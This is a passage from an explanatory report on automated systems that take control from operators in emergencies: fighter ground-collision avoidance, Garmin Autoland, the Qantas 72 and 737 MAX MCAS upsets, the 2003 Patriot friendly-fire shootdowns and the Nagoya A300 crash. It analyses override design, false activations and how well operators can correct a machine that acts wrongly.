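| 10° | 80 feet |
| 30° | 690 feet |
| 60° | 2,460 feet |

A floor of 1,000 feet would interrupt a pilot who had plenty of room in a shallow dive, and would act far too late in a steep one. The F-22 programme nonetheless chose a preset altitude and kept only the automatic recovery. This design is simpler but less suited to low flying.

### Why it waits until the last moment

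Three requirements governed the design, in order of priority, as Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

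Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities, even though it is the system's purpose. Engineers who cannot avoid both missed and false activations should therefore accept the missed ones. A missed activation leaves the pilot no worse off than in an F-16 without the system, while a false one could throw an aircraft out of formation or lead pilots to switch the system off.

To find out how late the system could act, the laboratory had pilots fly at the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to leave themselves less than about 1.5 seconds to react, so the engineers set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remained. A conscious pilot who knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before then, so if the aircraft has not turned away, that is strong evidence that something is wrong.

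A warning would have to come earlier than an automatic recovery, when skilled pilots may still be diving on purpose. Automatic braking in a car can also act later than a collision warning, but the difference matters more in fighters because their pilots fly close to the limit as part of the job.

Auto GCAS is a soft protection, meaning that pilots can override it or switch it off. They can also help its recovery by pulling harder than 5 g, so it has never required a pilot to accept a weaker escape than they could fly.

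In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 560 under the test conditions. The tests provide less evidence about false activations in daily flying, because the crews were deliberately triggering the system.

The technology took a long time to be approved. Shapiro reports that it worked in the early 1990s, but that the programme stopped because of a study of accidents in which pilots had lost their bearings. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the study had not related accidents to flying hours. When he did so, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react.

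### How many pilots has it saved?

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. That November, the system saved its first pilot by pulling the aircraft out of a steep strafing run. Less than two months later, it saved a second pilot during a training flight over the Mediterranean.

The best-documented Auto GCAS save took place over the American Southwest on 5 May 2016. A foreign student pilot, call sign Ocho, fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor called "recover" over the radio as the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* quotes Ocho's account that he woke, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and began to pull. The system had already started the recovery.

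Later totals differ slightly:

| Source | Period covered | Pilots saved | Aircraft saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Magazine | First four months | 2 | 2 |
| Shapiro | To May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Since September 2014, no end date | 12 | 11 |
| Lockheed Martin | Since late 2014, no end date | 13 | 12 |

The safest estimate is that Auto GCAS has saved at least 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The exact number today is uncertain because neither Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* nor the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* dates its total. The two pages most likely use the same list, with one more save in the manufacturer's version. Both count one more pilot than aircraft, which fits a single save of a two-seat jet.

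Counting a "save" also requires judging what would have happened without the system. Ocho would almost certainly have died. The first pilot saved was conscious and pulled 7 g himself, recovering about 1,300 feet higher than the system alone would have, so it is harder to be sure that he would have crashed without it. Still, the total has already passed the 10 lives that the Air Force predicted the system would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

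Pilots' trust was essential because they can switch the system off. Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues studied test pilots and found that their trust depended on the system avoiding nuisance activations and recovering the aircraft much as they would have. In later interviews with operational F-16 pilots, published in 2017, they found that most trusted the system, partly because of news of the saves, but kept some healthy scepticism. Interviews do not measure how often pilots turn the system off.

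### The crashes it did not prevent

Some pilots died because Auto GCAS reached their aircraft too late. In 2001, years after the system had worked in tests, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16, which did not have it, flew into the ground. Two more F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, as installation was beginning. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had saved wrote that it might have prevented both accidents. One happened on a landing approach, which is hard for any such system because the aircraft is meant to descend to the ground.

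The oldest F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to update, so engineers had to add digital processors before installing Auto GCAS. The research laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this kind of crash. The laboratory based this forecast on past accidents, and it applies only to jets with a working system, good navigation and an accurate map.

The ground-collision system does not prevent collisions with other aircraft, which caused 24% of F-16 losses in operations, almost as many as collisions with the ground. The Air Force therefore developed a second system, Auto ACAS, in which jets on training flights exchange data continuously. Their computers coordinate an escape, choosing from nine manoeuvres, and fly it at the last moment.

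Auto ACAS does not depend on two crews following coordinated advice, as TCAS did at Überlingen, because the computers on both aircraft carry out the manoeuvres they have coordinated. One manoeuvre, "maintain", is a hard protection that locks the pilot's controls until the danger has passed, because the other jet's escape relies on this one holding its course. But Auto ACAS works only between aircraft that carry the link. In July 2015 an F-16 on a training flight hit a civilian Cessna and killed the two people in it. Auto ACAS could not have coordinated with the Cessna, which did not carry the link.

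An automatic pull-up to avoid the ground can also put a jet in the path of another aircraft, and an automatic maneuver to avoid another aircraft can send it toward the ground. Auto ICAS combines both protections, so it has to rank the two dangers when the ground-avoidance and aircraft-avoidance commands conflict. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, calls it the first fully automatic integrated system of its kind. The F-35 received Auto GCAS, which only prevents ground collisions, in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force had once planned. Auto GCAS should eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

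### When nobody is able to fly

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, which does not help a pilot who stays unconscious. At 35,000 feet without oxygen, a person has roughly 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness. In August 2005, the pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 passed out after the cabin failed to pressurise. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel near Athens, and all 121 people on board died.

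An automatic emergency descent addresses the first part of this problem. When cabin pressure falls below a set level, the autopilot descends to an altitude where people can breathe. Garmin's Autoland, for small aircraft, can then complete the flight. It picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts the plan by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Anyone on board can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot has not touched the controls for a set time.

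Emergencies in which an aircraft needs to land without its pilot are real but rare. In 2024 a passenger had to land a King Air C90A after its pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest, as AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports. By October 2026, six years after regulators first certified Autoland, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and it had one recorded emergency activation, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. A month earlier, American and European regulators had also approved it for the single-engine PC-12 Pro.

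That activation happened on 20 December 2025 in a King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with only two pilots on board. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The system began an emergency descent by itself, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

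Neither pilot was incapacitated. They decided to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. It also described the system as "all-or-nothing", so they could not easily keep the help they wanted and decline the rest.

Autoland meanwhile broadcast "pilot incapacitation." The tower controller believed the King Air had no working radio and closed the airport to other traffic. Listeners on the emergency frequency briefly heard a pilot report the loss of pressure. Autoland had measured the cabin pressure correctly, but its report that the crew was incapacitated was wrong.

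The landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails 19 times in 20 could still succeed on its first attempt. The main reason to trust Autoland is the testing that regulators required before approving it.

The case for taking over without asking also weakens as the emergency goes on. During a rapid loss of pressure, a pilot may have less than a minute, so it makes sense to descend immediately. But one of Autoland's broadcasts came 19 minutes before the expected landing. That is enough time to ask the crew for a response, correct the broadcast if one of them answers, and still land the aircraft if nobody does.

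## What happens when the machine that takes control is wrong?

Autoland's mistake about the King Air's pilots affected only a radio message. A mistake about how the aircraft is flying can do far more damage. Since 2008, investigators have examined several flights on which an airliner's computers pushed the nose down for no good reason. The crews had from a few seconds to a few minutes to work out what was happening.

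### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, traces what followed to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which supply other systems with measurements such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. The faulty unit began sending short spikes of false values among correct ones, without flagging them as invalid. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, although the aircraft was near neither condition.

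Two minutes after the first false value, the flight control computers lowered the nose as if the aircraft were about to stall. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before it returned to its altitude. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia.

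### How the false readings passed the filter

For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three units' values, so a single faulty unit could not mislead them. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could agree on a wrong value and outvote a correct one. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added a filter:

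1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without checking it and returned to normal operation.

The third step was the weak point. A spike shorter than one second started the 1.2-second period but did not get the unit rejected. If a second spike was present when the period ended, the computers accepted it. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with these values:

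| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle of attack the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | A short spike, then correct values | 2.3°, the last good value |
| 1.2 seconds | A second spike of 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| From about 1.6 seconds | Correct again | Falling gradually from 26° |

The computers also limited how fast the value could change, which normally protected them from sudden jumps. Here the limit slowed the return to the correct value and kept the false stall protection active for about 1.8 seconds. Another flight control computer had taken over as master before the second pitch-down, but it used the same algorithm and data and produced the same error.

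The filter had stopped nearly all of the false readings on that flight. Airbus had designed it in 1991 and 1992, after flight tests exposed a problem with an earlier version, and had assumed that no fault in a single unit could defeat it. Nobody had tested it against repeated spikes because neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had ever seen any.

The ATSB calculated that one such event in 28 million flight hours was within the limit that regulators set for a "hazardous" failure, which is about one in 10 million hours. But a single event is weak evidence, and the record is also statistically compatible with a true rate almost five times as high, which would exceed the limit.

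The crew could have prevented the pitch-downs only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit, and they received no message instructing them to do so. The ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect them to work this out in two minutes. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006. The crew on that flight switched it off after 30 minutes, when they noticed a faint fault light, and the aircraft never left its flight path.

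### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing on the tail. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high reading. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

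Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit for each activation from 0.6° to 2.5°. Boeing then repeated its hazard assessment in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Airlines and pilots did not know any of this. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation of the first crash, calls MCAS an "undisclosed" system.

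Three crews are known to have met an MCAS activation caused by a false reading:

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | About 20° higher | Switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered each movement with the trim switches | Crashed, killing 189 |
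| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° higher | Switched off the electric trim, but apparently turned it back on | Crashed, killing 157 |

On Lion Air 610, the column began to shake to warn of a stall as the aircraft lifted off, and the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The crew reversed the movement, but five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Extending the flaps stopped the movements for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

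### The pilots that Boeing assumed

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate wrongly and rated the hazard "major", the second-lowest of four classes. A hazard's rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much protection the design needs against it.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions, taken from FAA guidance, that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, could counter it with the control column, and would follow the emergency procedure from memory. Pilots were also expected to take "immediate action" to remove the extra force on the column. According to accounts of the certification, Boeing's working figure for their response was three or four seconds.

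The two Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, and by then a ten-second movement is four-fifths complete. In a simulator test after the accident, the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot had not countered. Each movement takes ten seconds, with five seconds between them, so a crew that did little more than tap the trim switch would have roughly 25 seconds before this happened.

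Boeing had tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore had no shaking control column and no warnings of conflicting airspeed or altitude readings. They had one clear symptom to diagnose, whereas the accident crews had several, some of which pointed to other procedures. Of the three crews who faced the fault in flight, only one carried out the response Boeing had expected of trained pilots.

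The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing and the makers of all other airliners certified in the United States should re-examine every safety assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure. Where pilots might respond differently, the manufacturers should change the design, the procedures or the training. The FAA should also tell foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and write those methods into its rules. Two further recommendations are for cockpit systems that point pilots to the most urgent action when many alerts sound together. A study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that the available ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

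### The second crash

The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Lion Air crews had. In November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading, with instructions to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. According to the NTSB, Boeing gave all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the second crash.

The crew did move the switches, but switching off the electric trim also disabled the motor they needed to undo what MCAS had already done. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief trim inputs by the pilots, which suggests that they had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

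Investigators disagree about how to weigh the crew's actions. Ethiopia's final report names MCAS as the probable cause, and the NTSB and France's BEA took the unusual step of publishing separate comments, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The NTSB also concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor.

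Both views can be right. A crew that did everything correctly could have saved the aircraft, but an airliner that loses one vane to a bird should not need a flawless crew to survive. The NTSB itself had written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

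The upset lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice based on early data from the American authorities. It probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it.

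In a message quoted by AirInsight, Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on if an ELAC was running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and European and American regulators made the instructions compulsory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft needed the fix, and most of them had to go back to the previous software version. The FAA required airlines to modify or replace every affected computer.

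The NTSB's January 2026 report is more cautious than Airbus's announcement. It describes the software design as a possible contributing factor, does not mention radiation, and leaves the investigation open. An article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's May 2026 newsletter (SCSC, 2026) speculates that L104 introduced new functions without having another channel check them.

The Qantas investigation had also considered radiation, because a high-energy particle can strike a chip and change the data stored in it. The ATSB could neither confirm nor exclude this as the trigger for the false spikes, but it warned in 2011 that the hazard was growing as chips became smaller and that no specific certification requirement covered it.

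Unlike in the other cases, the computer in the JetBlue case did not take control from a pilot, because the autopilot was already flying. A machine also corrected the error, within a few seconds and apparently without any help from the crew. Alves and colleagues expect that aircraft with more autonomy will need this kind of correction, because designers will no longer be able to rely on a pilot to take over whenever the automation fails.

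### Why people struggle to correct it

Designers give a machine authority in an emergency because people would respond too slowly, so they cannot count on people to notice and stop a false activation in the same few seconds. On the Qantas flight, the captain reacted almost immediately, but the harm was done before his sidestick input had any effect.

MCAS fits this pattern less neatly, because Boeing added it to improve the aircraft's handling and the Lion Air crew had minutes to respond. The crew reversed more than 20 of its movements, but reversing one did not prevent the next. To prevent it, they had to identify the cause while flying by hand with the stall warning active, interrupting their diagnosis several times a minute to trim. As at Cali, a first response took much less time than a complete and correct one.

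The fault that misleads the machine can also mislead the crew. On both the Qantas flight and the 737 MAX, a false angle of attack set off the machine's action and the stall warnings together. The crew then had to diagnose the fault from instruments it had made unreliable. The Qantas crew received so many messages, repeating and replacing one another, that they could not work through them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) advises designers to plan each signal together with the others that may appear at the same time, because one can mask another. Testing each alert separately, as the MCAS simulations in effect did, misses these interactions.

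A comparison between machines that warn and machines that act should include the risk that the operator fails to stop a false activation. That risk may be much higher than it is in a test with a single, obvious fault.

### What designers can do about it

Comparing more than one sensor can keep a machine from acting on a faulty reading. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5° or more. The sensors differed by about 20° on both Lion Air flights and by about 59° on the Ethiopian one, so the new version would not have activated on any of the three flights.

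With two sensors, a computer can tell that the readings disagree but not which is correct, so it has to switch the function off. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, but losing stall protection, as Air France 447 did, is more serious. A third sensor lets the computers outvote a faulty one, but the Qantas aircraft had three and its computers still acted on faulty data. The comparison logic also has to work, including when it switches modes. The ATSB singled out these transitions as something safety analysts should test.

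Designers can limit how much the machine can do, and how often. The A330's protections could move the elevators by only about 10° in total. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed a high reading for two seconds, longer than a spike could last before the computers rejected the unit producing it. In Airbus's simulations of a false pitch-down just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The computers also turned off the stall protection during the second upset. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was very unlikely to destroy an aircraft.

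The original MCAS limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total movement. The new version acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column alone. Nobody died on the A330 and 346 people died on the two 737s, but this is not a fair test of the limits, because the A330 was at 37,000 feet and the 737s had only just taken off. However, the A330's limits were also designed to work near the ground.

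**Operators need to know what the machine does and how to stop it.** Airbus sent airlines a procedure for the faulty air data unit eight days after the Qantas accident. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault on 27 December 2008, its crew switched the unit off after 28 seconds. The crew in 2006 took 30 minutes. This is only one flight, and spikes could still have lined up within those 28 seconds. But it is direct evidence that a clear instruction can greatly shorten the response. The Ethiopian crash is evidence that an instruction may not be enough.

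Operators should train under realistic conditions. After the first 737 MAX crash, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions to pilots but not to train them in using those instructions, Aviation Week notes. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required simulator training that included MCAS. Manufacturers can also use this kind of training to check their assumptions by recording how long ordinary crews take to respond when all the alerts are sounding.

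**People need protection from the sudden movement itself.** More than 60 passengers on the Qantas flight were seated with their belts unfastened. Those without belts had far more injuries, and worse ones, than those wearing them.

Airbus rewrote the A330's filter to drop the 1.2-second period and to reject a sensor whose readings oscillate. The logic of the change is convincing, but confirming it from the safety record will take a long time. The old filter caused one accident in 28 million flight hours, so Airbus would need about 84 million hours without an accident of the same kind to be 95% confident that the new one has a lower accident rate.

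## Should the operator be able to take control back?

All three crews who faced a faulty MCAS had switches that would stop it, but only one landed safely. An override helps only if the operator realises it is needed and has time to use it. Operators too slow to act may also be too slow to stop the machine, but without an override nobody can stop a false activation.

Designers have four main ways to let the operator step in:

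| Design | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window before the machine acts | A false activation that the operator recognises in time | Delays every correct action, and an overloaded operator's silence counts as consent |
| Override by pedal, column or steering force | A false activation already under way | Comes after some of the harm, and the machine may misread the force or fight it |
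| Dedicated switch | A machine that keeps acting wrongly | The operator has to know which switch to use, and it may disable something useful |
| Switching the system off beforehand | A known fault, or conditions the system handles badly | Gives no protection in a real emergency, and the operator may forget that it is off |

### What a veto window costs

The car in the earlier worked example, travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can just stop if it brakes 1.56 seconds before impact. If it gives the driver a veto window at that point and brakes only when the window closes, it hits the obstacle at:

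impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × speed × length of the window)

With braking at 8 m/s², this is 20 m/s multiplied by the square root of the window in seconds. The spread of response times used earlier, with a median of 1.5 seconds and one driver in twenty slower than 2.9, gives the share of drivers who could veto in time:

| Veto window | Drivers fast enough to veto | Impact speed if the danger is real |
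|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Under 1% | 51 km/h |
| 1 second | 16% | 72 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 50% | 88 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 76% | 90 km/h (no braking) |

Every window in the table is either too short for almost anyone to use or too long to keep most of the benefit. The machine could open a two-second window earlier, 3.56 seconds before impact, and still stop in time, but it would then have to assess the danger from 89 metres away and would make more false detections.

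### Overriding a machine that has already started

An override during the action does no harm when the machine is right, but it cannot undo what the machine has already done. If a car travelling at 90 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the accelerator, the car will have slowed to 47 km/h. If it starts with partial braking at 4 m/s², it will have slowed only to 68 km/h. An override is therefore more useful when the machine's first stages are gentle.

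Inagaki doubts that drivers can override emergency braking in practice, because they would have to notice the problem, judge it, decide and act within a few seconds. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which government, carmakers and universities have run since 1991, nonetheless adopted guidelines under which a driver must be able to override an assistance system while it is acting.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, put a number on the value of an unreliable override. In their model, the machine is in control and the human's attempt to take over succeeds only with probability p. Trying has a cost, such as the attention it takes or the risk in the handover itself. In simplified form, it is worth trying when:

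expected saving from human control ≥ cost of trying ÷ p

If the override works nine times in ten, the saving has to be only 1.1 times the cost of trying. If it works three times in ten, the saving has to be 3.3 times the cost, so the operator should tolerate worse performance from the machine before intervening. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on holding a small drone at a set altitude, but left measuring p, the override's success rate, for real operators to later work.

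A dedicated switch is harder to operate by accident than a pedal, and it makes the operator's intention clear. Auto GCAS has an override switch that the pilot can use during a recovery. But the operator must first work out which system is at fault, and the switch may disable something the crew needs, as it did on the 737 MAX. Switching a system off beforehand avoids the time pressure, as it did for the Qantas crew that had a procedure for the faulty air data unit.

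### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In a missile attack, operators may have a minute or less to stop a machine from firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the American Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is a veto window (level 6 on the scale of automation). The operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years, thinks automatic mode is unsuitable against aircraft, but that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for manual control.

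During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, they successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They relied on three things:

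- **The symbol on the radar screen.** The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were very broad.
- **The lack of an identification signal.** The battery sent an encrypted query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted code common to all coalition aircraft, because nobody had loaded it.
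- **Their training.** They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as friendly. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

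A minute was far more time than the crew needed to press a button, so their reaction speed was not the problem. Almost all their information came through the system they would have had to overrule. Pilots who receive a TCAS advisory are in a similar position, but TCAS is usually right.

The official review came from a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles. The encrypted identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in exercises.

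Because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles, a missing reply was weak evidence that a target was hostile. If identification failed for only 1 friendly aircraft in 100, 40 friendly aircraft would fail to reply for every enemy missile. The two wrong engagements were about one for every 20,000 coalition flights, but they made up 18% of everything the American units fired at.

### A safeguard that fired the missile

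After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked the target again.

On 2 April, one battery and then a second reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to a summary by US Central Command, in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If so, the second report may have added little independent evidence.

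The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

The standby setting worked as intended until someone released it. Its flaw was that the same order meant both "prepare" and "fire". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

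The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the change in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed stopping. A missed engagement can be deadly, as in February 1991, when a Scud missile that a Patriot battery failed to engage killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

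All the reviews called for more human control. A 2003 Army briefing recommended operating the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board asked for a protocol with more operator oversight of major actions, along with new displays, software and training. Hawley, however, considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned his study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also writes that with a poorly trained crew, such a system is in effect fully automatic.

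### American policy on time-critical defence

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

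Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles appears to qualify. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still show its status clearly and give trained operators a clear procedure for turning functions on and off. If it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

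These requirements address some of the failures of 2003. A display that made the automatic mode obvious might have prevented the order that destroyed the F/A-18. The requirements would have helped less with the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down knew how to hold fire and saw no reason to.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that the revision could endanger American and allied forces if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The same month, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that sets its own rules on human judgment and responsibility and urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,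 Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Nagoya: when pilot and autopilot fight

Unlike the Patriot crews, the pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to overrule their machine, and it worked against them. On 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying the Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode at about 1,000 feet. This mode makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The crew then switched on the autopilot while the mode was still active.

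The first officer still wanted to land, so he pushed the control column forward to lower the nose. The column moves only the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. The autopilot was set to climb, and responded by turning the whole stabiliser nose-up, from about 5° to about 12°, close to its limit. In this mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot.

The pilot and the autopilot each counteracted the other. An autopilot uses the stabiliser to cancel any lasting force that keeps the nose from where it should be, such as one caused by a shift in weight, and this one could not distinguish the pilot's push from such a force. The pilot felt the nose resisting and pushed harder.

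A simple model shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose the pilot and autopilot each keep adding control equally fast as long as the nose is not where they want it. If the pilot wants the nose at 0° and the autopilot wants it at 10°, the nose settles at 5°. The aircraft then looks steady, but the pilot is adding nose-down control and the autopilot is adding nose-up control at the same rate. This continues until one reaches a limit or lets go, and the other's accumulated control suddenly takes effect.

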